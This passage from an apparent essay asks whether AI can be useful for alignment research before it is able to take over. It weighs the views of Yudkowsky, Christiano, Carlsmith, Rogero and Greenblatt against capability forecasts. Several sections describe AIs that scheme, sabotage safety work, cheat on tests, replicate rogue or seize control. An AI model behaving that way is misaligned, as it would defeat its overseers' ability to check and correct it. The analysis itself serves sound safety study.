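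Part of the reason is the subject matter. A system that designs tiny machines needs to know a lot of physics and chemistry, but with luck it might never think hard about people. One that solves alignment has to write AI code and, in Yudkowsky's view, model human psychology in tremendous detail. The code could go into a more powerful successor, and the system could use its detailed knowledge of people to manipulate them. He thinks the first workable solution, if there ever is one, will consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about such topics.

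Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous than proving theorems because humans have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky accepted this as one factor and added two more. Science requires hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model that world. It may also require new experiments, and designing an experiment is a kind of planning, since it means finding a set-up whose results will distinguish between two hypotheses. An AI that only studied data other people had gathered would be safer than one that ran experiments, though still more dangerous than one that only proved theorems.

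His last objection is that the task is circular, because an AI that people could trust to build a safe AGI for them would already have to be fully aligned. This is a strong argument against handing over the whole problem, but a much weaker one against asking an AI for help with parts of it that humans can check.

### Mathematics as a test

The two men nearly agreed about the safe end of this ranking. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's theory ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, and it didn't. Yudkowsky said that if proving theorems could save the world, with no need to explain them to humans, he would drop every other plan and pursue that one. If aliens promised a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, he would try to build a shallow mind that had memorised an enormous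 number of proof patterns by practising against itself, with a separate search program to direct it. It might produce the proof without understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his theory didn't rule it out.

Ngo had in mind a more ambitious AI that understood mathematics, and perhaps a range of other sciences, more deeply than humans. In his write-up, he predicted that AIs would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research while they were still much less general than people expected. Yudkowsky commented that he was fine with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He saw designing microscopic machinery as different, and thought it was no coincidence that this could lead to a pivotal act while a proof could not.

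The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which mathematicians use to estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, places the proof at the end of an extraordinary six months. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which is another of the Millennium problems. A month later it released 706 significant results in one day.

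Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within hours, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. A day after the release, mathematicians and programmers certified the result in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in their standard library, and they ran the proof checkers on an inert copy that any malicious code in the original couldn't reach. People could therefore know that the proof was correct without trusting Claude or understanding the proof, which is the advantage that Ngo and Yudkowsky had both seen in mathematics.

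Claude did much more than fill in details. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter about their collaboration. Alpöge wrote that he wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that Claude far outpaced him after he guided it to the matching setting for the real problem. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a related problem, which relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a zero repeats. Multiplicity is hard to find among whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. A sum over a million numbers would need a chain of a thousand lifts.

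### What the proof means for each side

Yudkowsky's concession was about a narrow, shallow prover. Claude is a general model, and people use the same family of models to write software and answer questions. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, its programming tool. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), Alpöge used an unreleased version and prompted it patiently. So the greatest mathematical ability yet seen in an AI arrived together with many other abilities, much as the comparison with cars would suggest.

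The proof is modest support for Yudkowsky's argument. Anthropic sells general models and had no reason to remove this one's other skills. Nobody has shown that a system built only to prove theorems couldn't have found the same proof, so the result is better evidence of what companies choose to build than of which abilities can exist without the others.

The order of events gives Ngo's argument more support. He expected AI to become superhuman in mathematics well before it could take over, and a general model has now proved the most famous open conjecture in the subject without any catastrophe. The proof also fits his remark that humans might help less general AIs achieve much more by filling in the gaps, since Alpöge chose the approach and Claude carried it further than he could.

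The absence of a takeover doesn't show whether Claude is inside the window. Claude may be unable to take over, or able but unwilling, and the proof doesn't help distinguish these cases. Yudkowsky's view also didn't imply that a catastrophe should already have happened, since he had said in advance that the Riemann hypothesis might be solved first.

The proof does weigh against one old picture of how mathematics could be dangerous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Williams recalls, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to help it. Alpöge and Claude finished their proof about six weeks after the OpenAI result that begins Williams's timeline, without anything of that kind happening. An AI can evidently search for a proof without seizing outside resources, at least when the proof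 turns out to be within reach. Bostrom's AI had far more power to act, so a stronger system stuck on a harder problem might still try to seize them.

Yudkowsky reacted to the news with alarm. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argued that the earlier results could have been on famous problems that happened to be easy for machines, whereas people had named this hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which isn't yet weapons-grade, though the same process may soon produce uranium that is. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI.

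This is consistent with what he said in 2021, because a canary is meant to give warning before the miners are harmed. But the source of the danger has changed. In the debate he treated proving theorems as comparatively safe because a narrow system might manage it. In 2026 he is alarmed by a general training method that works wherever a computer can score the answer, and mathematics is just the first field where it became impossible to ignore.

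Williams considers the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not carry very far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The leading models did poorly in Hong's trial of real work, which is reasonably consistent with this. If Williams is right, abilities separate more easily than Yudkowsky supposes, though not necessarily in a helpful way. Models could still become good at research on making AI more capable, because a computer can score many of its results, while remaining poor at tasks like planning a wedding, where it can score few.

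The timing is less ambiguous. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected it in about 2035. Anyone who had planned to stop and reassess when AI proved the hypothesis would have thought they had nine years left.

### Which premises evidence can settle

The claim that a pivotal act is needed is mostly about politics and economics, and facts about either can change it. During the debate, Yudkowsky said that buying a significant amount of time would take an international effort on the scale of the Second World War. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Ngo's write-up, pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on one Dutch manufacturer, ASML, for its lithography machines. He guessed that if ASML and its suppliers vanished,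 the rest of the world would replace them within ten years but not within two. In response, Yudkowsky lowered his estimate somewhat, to a still enormous effort on the scale of the First World War.

The premise about training is also empirical. It is a prediction about which abilities will appear together, and in what order, when developers train models by the methods they actually use. Yudkowsky treated the question as empirical in the case of mathematics when he allowed that developers might not be able to get a superhuman theorem prover without agency.

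The two premises about search are harder to test. Ngo asked what the theory had correctly predicted in advance, because he couldn't tell whether "consequentialism" was a sharp concept or only a suggestive one. He compared his position to being told by the financier George Soros that some event confirms Soros's theory of reflexivity. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo should ask whether the theory applies to the case at hand, as we do with calculus, which nobody expects to discover a planet. Ngo accepted this for calculus, because its application to mechanics is well defined enough to leave little room for confusion, but he didn't think the same was true of consequentialism.

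Ngo has the stronger case here, because so much depends on how the idea applies. A plan that could force history toward a narrow set of outcomes would, almost by definition, have to deal with obstacles, including human ones, but it is far from obvious that useful research needs such plans. Claude's proof needed long and inventive reasoning, but no step in it had to overcome a person. Soares also acknowledged that the mathematical theorems behind the theory imply that an effective plan must aim in some direction but don't specify which. So even if Yudkowsky is right about search, his conclusion about the window depends on how much of the work people want from AI requires steering the world, which varies by task.

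## Helping with alignment research versus solving it

Yudkowsky asked what an AI would need to save the world, which puts the window's lower edge about as high as it can go. An AI far below that level might still halve the time a researcher spends on an experiment. Where the edge lies depends on how much alignment research people want to hand over to AI, and proposals range from a coding assistant to a replacement for the whole field.

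### A ladder of research help

At the lowest level of assistance, AI speeds up human researchers by writing their code and running their experiments, while they decide what to study and what the results mean. The work that people still do limits the gain. If coding and experiments take up half of a 100-day project and AI does that half ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days, so the researcher works only about 1.8 times as fast.

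At the next level, AI runs whole projects that someone else has specified. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI systems have already done this for ten known alignment failures, but only ones that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. People still have to decide which failures matter and whether a better score means a safer model.

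On a higher rung, AI replaces the best human researchers. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls this an "alignment MVP", short for "minimum viable product". It is AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He considers it a better first goal than an aligned superintelligence. It can't be harder to build, since an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify, and people can then use it for the rest of the problem. Humans may still supervise the work. On the top rung, which he calls "hand-off", they no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good.

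Carlsmith expects any AI able to cause a loss of control to be capable of top-level alignment research too. One of his reasons is that a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself if it wanted successors that shared its goals. This somewhat eases the worry that AI will be dangerous long before it is useful. But an AI could take over by hacking and manipulation first and work on alignment afterwards, so it might become dangerous before it is capable of that research.

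### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and Yudkowsky's best-known opponent on these questions, accepted much of Yudkowsky's case. He thought AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and he expected little time between weak systems and very strong ones. But he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AIs could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Together these could greatly reduce the risk even if no single contribution was decisive. Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

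Christiano also disagreed about the order of events. He expected AI to contribute in small ways, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before it could double the pace of AI research. AI that could double that pace should also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. He pictured systems that learn on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine their skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. He thought people could check the results, because verifying a solution is much easier than producing one in almost every field. He granted that this doesn't remove the problem, since AIs might fail at alignment just as humans had.

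The first part of that forecast has come true, since AI now does useful work on less demanding alignment research tasks and no catastrophe came first. His claim about the point when AI research doubles its pace is harder to judge, because it depends on how much alignment research AI can do by then.

A review written for the forum LessWrong's retrospective on 2022 challenged the assumption in Christiano's post that progress will stay gradual. Christiano had earlier modelled progress as a quantity x that grows at a rate equal to its own square, dx/dt = x². The curve is smooth but reaches infinity in a finite time, and at any level x that point is 1/x years away, though nobody expects a literal infinity. The reviewer suggested that AI designed specifically to improve itself might follow a second curve, which starts lower and then overtakes the first.

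Suppose the second curve is dx/dt = 5x² and the two cross when x is 0.2. Ability doesn't jump at the crossing, but the time left falls from five years to one. Even if Christiano is right that AI becomes useful step by step, the last steps could come too fast for anyone to use them.

The reviewer agreed with Christiano that checking is easier than producing, and criticised Yudkowsky for ignoring this. But a method that relies on checking still has to be nearly foolproof. More broadly, Christiano hopes to divide a hard judgement into small pieces that people can check separately, like the lines of a formal proof. The reviewer doubted that research can be divided this way, because a reader may have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject to follow a complicated informal argument, and nobody can learn that from one small piece.

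### Rogero and Greenblatt

In October 2025 Joe Rogero published *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, a post in the sequence *Against Muddling Through*, which is aimed especially at plans that rely on AIs for most of the alignment work. Rogero started from a thought experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagined AIs that outdo top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields. Rogero thought there was perhaps a 60% chance that such abilities would be enough for a takeover.

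Rogero was more than 90% confident that an AI smart enough to solve alignment would be smart enough to wonder why it should. Human instructions are full of conflicts and ambiguities, and an AI can't stop to ask about every one, so it has to be good at reconciling competing aims. That would probably make it good at examining its own aims. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what drives AIs. Rogero thought it would very likely discover that its goals differed from ours.

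Rogero doubted that using weaker AIs would avoid the problem. Even if some range of ability were enough for alignment but not for rebellion, Rogero expected it to be too narrow to reach safely with present tools, and expected the leading companies to rush past it. The post calls the combination "an unstable equilibrium at best, and an outright impossibility at worst".

Greenblatt partly agreed with this. He didn't claim that AIs too weak to rebel could fully automate safety work. If people deferred to AIs on all of it, those AIs could take over "almost by definition", since nobody would be in a position to catch them. But he thought that before that point people might get a lot of helpful labour out of weaker AIs, even misaligned ones, and could use it to align the first AIs just capable enough to take the research over from people.

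He also asked why Rogero assumed that those AIs would have misaligned goals. Rogero answered that the premise implied it, because anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need it to solve alignment. Yudkowsky had made the same circularity argument in 2021. Greenblatt replied that a system barely able to do the research might be much easier to align than a vastly superhuman one. He thought it plausible that such systems wouldn't scheme (secretly pursue goals of their own), either by default or after dedicated work to prevent it.

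The two also meant different things by "alignment". For Rogero, an aligned AI steers entirely towards human values and would still do so after long reflection. Greenblatt needed AIs that robustly try to do what people intend when people rely on them for safety research, including on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. He considered this a much weaker requirement, though probably still hard to meet.

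### Whether partial progress makes the next system safer

Rogero pointed out in the comments that Greenblatt's plan works only if partial progress on alignment makes more capable systems much safer, and doubted that it does. *Alignment progress doesn't compensate for higher capabilities*, posted three days later, explained this doubt. It argued that an AI without the right fundamental goal is opposed to us, and either it is smart enough to notice this and win or it isn't. Making it 15% aligned instead of 10% would change only what it did after winning.

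Rogero applied this to another of Greenblatt's scenarios, in which a company spends 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of takeover. Greenblatt suggested that a shortage of computing power might slow capability research more than alignment research, so the 5% would achieve more than its size suggests. Rogero replied that the difference would have to be several orders of magnitude to make up for both the small budget and the harder problem.

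People disagree even about how well aligned current models are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Another post by Rogero, from October 2025, is titled *LLMs are badly misaligned*. Both could be right about the same model if one refers to how it behaves now and the other to what it would do with unlimited power.

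The width of the window depends on how each new model behaves when it has slightly more power than the last. Carlsmith points out that if we know Bob, we can be confident he won't stab us when we hand him a butcher's knife. This is a good reply to the claim that tests without a real chance of takeover teach us nothing. It is less reassuring about a new model, which resembles the one we tested but is more capable. Partial progress helps if the methods that made one generation trustworthy mostly work on the next, and researchers can test that repeatedly while the models are still too weak to take over. Rogero's all-or-nothing standard gives no reason to expect the methods to fail at any particular step, but success at earlier steps doesn't guarantee success at the last one.

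Even if Rogero is right about goals, making it harder for an AI to win would be very valuable if its ability to win decides the outcome. Less capable AIs could help with this by securing the world's software, without anyone first determining those AIs' goals. Rogero's argument is therefore stronger against trusting AIs with alignment than against using them to raise the upper edge of the window.

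### Work that is hard to check

An AI capable of good alignment research may still not provide it because people can't tell good work from bad. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty varies with the kind of research. Some work only has to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where people can test whether an explanation predicts an experiment's result. He worries most about conceptual research, such as a theory of what makes a system an agent, or an overall case that a new model is safe. People can evaluate that only by thinking and arguing about it, and philosophers have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

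Scheming AIs would make this worse, because they could sabotage the work or hold back their best ideas. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that honest mistakes may be enough to cause a disaster. Training rewards an AI for research that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones those judges miss. Some may be errors no human would make, which reviewers wouldn't think to look for.

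A set of papers can mislead even if each one is correct. Suppose ten studies all find that a new model isn't scheming, and each had a 10% chance of missing a scheming model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is one in ten billion. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all of them fail when it is false, the chance is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these hidden correlations than human research, because copies of one model share the same training and blind spots.

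The problem grows as people delegate more of the research to AIs. When AIs only run experiments, people judge how far the results apply outside the laboratory. At later stages, AIs invent the measures of alignment, and people become more like a funding body reading reports from its grant-holders. A flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that relied on it.

Most sciences recover from such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an "aether", and gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

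Carlsmith is more hopeful, because automated experiments could improve the methods of checking. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, reach the right results with the AI's help. If a method of checking works there, it might also help people judge alignment research they don't fully understand. Such tests are hardest to build for philosophy and forecasting, which most resemble the work he worries about.

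### When capability research speeds up first

Carlsmith uses the name "uneven capability arrival" for the worry that AI will automate capability research much earlier than safety work. The main reason to expect this is that capability research is easier to check, and developers can train an AI directly on tasks they can score.

Suppose AI does all checkable work ten times as fast, and that such work makes up 90% of capability research but only half of alignment research. A 100-day capability project would then take 19 days, and a 100-day alignment project would take 55. The same AI makes capability research 5.3 times as fast and alignment research 1.8 times as fast. Christiano was right that AI would accelerate both, but in this example alignment research falls further behind.

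The imbalance may be permanent. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that revenue, or even the world's output of chips and electricity, can ultimately show whether capability research is succeeding, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Capability researchers can also recover from failure and try again. The commenter concluded that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

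Carlsmith also mentions several considerations on the other side. Bad evaluation slows capability research too. A model that cheats on coding tests is less useful for engineering, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the cheating. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power. These factors help experimental alignment research more than conceptual work, and AI companies may not need to solve the problems with conceptual work to keep accelerating their own research.

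### Breakthroughs or ordinary work

Whether AI that can help with alignment research but not solve alignment is enough depends on what alignment still needs. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) treats it mainly as a large amount of work. The post ranks AI safety as harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme, measured in person-years, and offers a guess that the work is 10–20% done. If the amount of work is the main obstacle, AI that doubles researchers' productivity would shorten the job, and the window opens early. The post still concludes that the field probably won't finish in time at its present rate. Person-years also don't measure how much harm a failure would do. Early boiler explosions killed people nearby, but other engineers could then build better boilers, and a failure of alignment might not leave anyone able to try again.

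A commenter on Rogero's post feared that alignment might be like digging in unknown ground, where any number of workers can shovel sand but may then hit bedrock. Researchers elsewhere distinguished the total work a discovery takes from how brilliant its discoverer has to be. Rockets took far more labour than Maxwell's equations, but fewer people could have found the equations. If alignment needs a breakthrough like Maxwell's, thousands of competent AI assistants might not solve it. The lower edge of the window would then rise to the ability needed for that breakthrough, which could be near or above the upper edge.

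Recent mathematics weakens one part of this pessimism. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can contribute rare insights as well as routine labour, but a computer could check that proof. Carlsmith makes a similar point about Einstein, whose theory was a huge conceptual advance that physicists could test by its predictions. An alignment breakthrough could be just as original and still fall within the window, provided that people could tell it was right.

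The hardest case is a breakthrough that nobody can test on a weaker system, and Yudkowsky thinks alignment is like this. Responding to the review of Christiano's post, he said that people couldn't guess the solution even with some safe attempts on weaker AIs, and that humanity should stop and enhance its own intelligence first. Time could also be a problem. If the field has to rethink its foundations three times, and each new approach depends on the failure of the last, running more copies of an AI won't let the field do all three at once.

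Carlsmith assumes that a safe superintelligence will need conceptual advances that are hard to check. But he is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't, just as people didn't have to make great progress in physics to build an AI that can do physics. If he is right, ordinary experimental work could produce AIs that then look for those advances. Otherwise, AI labour might improve the experiments for years without bringing anyone closer to a solution. It could still produce evidence that the problem is that hard, which he thinks would help people argue for holding development back.

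## Published estimates of where the two edges lie

Most published forecasts about powerful AI give a date by which it will reach some level of ability. Few forecasters say whether that level lies below, inside or above the window. Their numbers can still help locate the edges, as long as we keep track of what kind of AI each forecaster had in mind.

### Greenblatt's levels

In December 2024, Ryan Greenblatt proposed measuring AIs by how much they speed up the labour that goes into AI research. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a 3x AI as one that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times as fast, and a 10x AI as one that matches a tenfold speed-up. The baseline is employees with only the AI that was public in January 2023. Greenblatt's scale places AI that dominates top human experts above both levels. Such an AI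 beats those experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely, works at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much.

Tripling the labour less than triples the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. Greenblatt assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from better software. A 3x AI adds twice the labour that humans already supply, but he cuts that addition by a quarter because experiments have to wait for chips. Software then improves at 2.5 times its usual rate, and the overall pace is 2/5 × 2.5 + 3/5 = 1.6 times normal. For 10x AIs he guesses about 3.2 times, which implies that nearly 40% of the added labour is lost, since the shortage of chips matters more as labour grows.

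He also guessed how long a task each kind of AI could handle, measured by the time a human would need: 4 hours for 3x AIs, 2 days for 10x AIs and over a year for AIs that dominate top experts. He put three question marks after the first two figures. A 3x AI would feel about as smart as a weak junior engineer, and a 10x AI like a median engineer at a top AI company.

Greenblatt doesn't say at which of these levels takeover becomes possible. If Rogero's 60% guess about similar AIs is right, the upper edge is more likely than not at or below the third level. The first two levels are relevant to the lower edge, but only for research that makes AI more capable.

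AI has since reached the task length on Greenblatt's scale before the speed-up he paired with it. Cotra, who now works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at software tasks of around 12 hours, three times the length Greenblatt had matched with a 3x AI. The speed-up came later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. That implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, slightly above Greenblatt's figure for 3x AIs. This estimate is uncertain because, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes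 other companies' models.

The definition could also miss some dangerous AIs. A commenter pointed out that companies now train models partly on data that other AIs generate and grade, and that faster employees might not be able to replace this work. Greenblatt narrowed the definition to work that employees would otherwise do. The commenter answered that an AI could then score below 2x and still be so good at mass-producing training exercises that it set off an intelligence explosion.

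### From automated research to AI that beats everyone

Greenblatt later wished he had included another level, AI that can fully automate AI research. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), he raised his probability that AI would reach it by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He had seen AIs complete software projects that would take people months, as long as the results were easy to check. He still found their judgement poor and improving more slowly than their other abilities.

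In a later interview (*Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Greenblatt expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats all humans on the job, including at jobs nobody trained it for, around 2033. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, imagined dropping the second kind of AI into Texas politics in the 1940s and watching it outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson. Such an AI would have much of what a takeover requires, while an AI that fully automates AI research is already well past most definitions of useful. The time between the two milestones is therefore a rough measure of how long people would have at the very top of the window.

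The two dates are two or three years apart, but Greenblatt thinks that once AIs fully automate AI research, the second milestone will probably follow within a year. These estimates are consistent because the gap between two median dates can be longer than the median time between the events. Suppose each of two steps independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, but both steps are quick only 36% of the time, so the median for finishing both is eleven years. The two median dates are therefore ten years apart, even though the second step most often takes one year.

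Greenblatt's spring forecast shows the same effect. His medians for AI research parity and for AI that dominates top experts were about 3.5 years apart, but he estimated a median wait of only 1.75 years between them, given parity before 2035. (Parity in a field is the point at which firing all its human workers would be better than going back to the AI of 2020.) Subtracting one published median from another tends to overestimate the width of the window. The wait is even shorter if parity arrives early, because worlds where AI automates research soon are also worlds where progress is fast.

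### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional company through a series of AI systems. Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. Agent-3, a superhuman coder, arrives in March 2027. Agent-4 outdoes human AI researchers and works against its makers, and Agent-5 is superintelligent. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* dates the superhuman coder partly from the growing length of tasks that AIs can finish, provided the AIs work at least as quickly and cheaply as people.

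The scenario is relevant to both edges but doesn't give a threshold for either. In it, Agent-3 is past the lower edge for AI research, and Agent-2 already has one ability an AI might need for a takeover. AI advances from superhuman coder to superintelligence within 2027.

Progress at first fell behind this schedule. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate the same stretch would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the figure to about 75%. After METR published its findings on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up research by an amount the scenario had placed five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4%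 chance. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

These forecasts shift by more than the width of the window they are used to estimate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that automates coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. That shift is longer than the time between superhuman coder and superintelligence in the scenario.

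### Numbers near the upper edge

The clearest published statement about takeover concerns a very high level of ability. In 2026, Cotra set out six milestones in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, three for AI research and three for AI production, which includes everything from mines and power plants to chips. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make any progress there without humans. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would speed the field up.

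Cotra writes that at the last milestone, supremacy in production, it would be "trivial" for AI systems to take over if they wanted to, because every country would by then depend on a fully automated military. That milestone is a ceiling for the upper edge, which could be far lower. She thought adequacy in AI research was very close and might already have been reached. She expected research parity a couple of years after adequacy, and research supremacy within another year. Greenblatt's spring post gives her medians as early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production.

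In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thought it more likely than not that AI could keep itself running without people within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty years. An AI that killed everyone before it could do this would soon stop working. But it might take control and keep people at their jobs, so Lee's median isn't an estimate of when takeover becomes possible.

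MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would have governments ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Greenblatt puts GPT-3, from 2020, at about 3 × 10^23 operations and guesses that Anthropic's Mythos took a little over a thousand times as many. By these figures, the cap is about three times what GPT-3 used and less than a three-hundredth of what Mythos used. A cap this low leaves a margin for better training methods, which get more ability from the same number of operations, so it isn't evidence that a model just above the cap could take over.

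METR's tests of particular models give a rough lower bound for the dangerous edge. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model that could handle tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes, to be a low-risk step in terms of both automating AI research and "rogue replication", in which an AI copies itself and survives outside its developer's control. Nearly a year later, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

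Of the estimates given in calendar time, Paul Christiano's is the most alarming. In a November interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. He put the risk of takeover over the same year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers pressed on without precautions that slowed them down. Only the first figure bears directly on the upper edge, because it concerns what AI will be able to do, while the risk of takeover also depends on whether AI would attempt it.

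### Anthropic, Patel and Erdil

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* collects the company's descriptions of this AI. It would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work alone on tasks that take weeks. It could run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Such a system would be above the lower edge for almost any purpose. In these descriptions, Anthropic doesn't say whether the system could take over, but it mentions few limits on what the system could do.

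In that post, from late 2025, Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance. He proposed to call it false if, by the start of July 2027, AIs obviously couldn't automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. To see what the forecast required, he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 and arrived at full automation of AI research in February. On that timeline, a window that opened with automated research and closed with powerful AI would last about a month.

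His main reason for doubt was that METR's trend pointed to tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 was most of the way there by March, which weakens that reason. One item in the description, proving unsolved theorems, has also plainly come true. But METR's judgement of Mythos 5.2 supports his doubt. The deadline is still seven months away.

In November, Patel (2026) estimated in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He argues from mathematics, where AIs can solve well-specified problems but can't found new fields. He thinks this limitation matters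 less in AI research, because companies want methods that work and care little about theory.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AIs would improve themselves explosively on a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two disagree about how fast AI would cross the window, and neither said at what level of ability either edge lies.

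### The estimates side by side

| Author | Date | Edge | Unit | Value | Stated confidence | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Dec 2024 | Lower, for AI research | Labour speed-up and task length | 3x: 4 hours; 10x: 2 days; dominates experts: over a year | Rough guesses | 12-hour tasks by March 2026; overall speed-up from AI about 1.7 times by autumn |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | Past lower; upper not stated | Description and date | Nobel-level AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | "Expect" | Open; Greenblatt gave it 6% in late 2025 |
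| AI 2027 | Apr 2025 | Both, within a story | Named systems and dates | Superhuman coder in March 2027, superintelligence the same year | A scenario | Behind schedule in February 2026; speed-up five months ahead in November |
| Rogero | Oct 2025 | Upper, takeover | Description | AI that outdoes top experts in most digital fields | About 60% | Untested |
| MIRI | Nov 2025 | Upper, with a margin | Training operations | 10^24 | None; a proposed legal limit | Frontier models already far above it |
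| METR | Nov 2025 | Floor under upper | Task length | Low risk at 2 h 42 min | Length between 75 and 350 min | Later models handle longer tasks |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Lower, for AI research | Date | Research parity in early 2031 | Median; 30% by end of 2028 | Anthropic's pace roughly doubled |
| Cotra | 2026 | Ceiling on upper | Share of work without humans | Takeover "trivial" at supremacy in production | None for takeover | Not reached |
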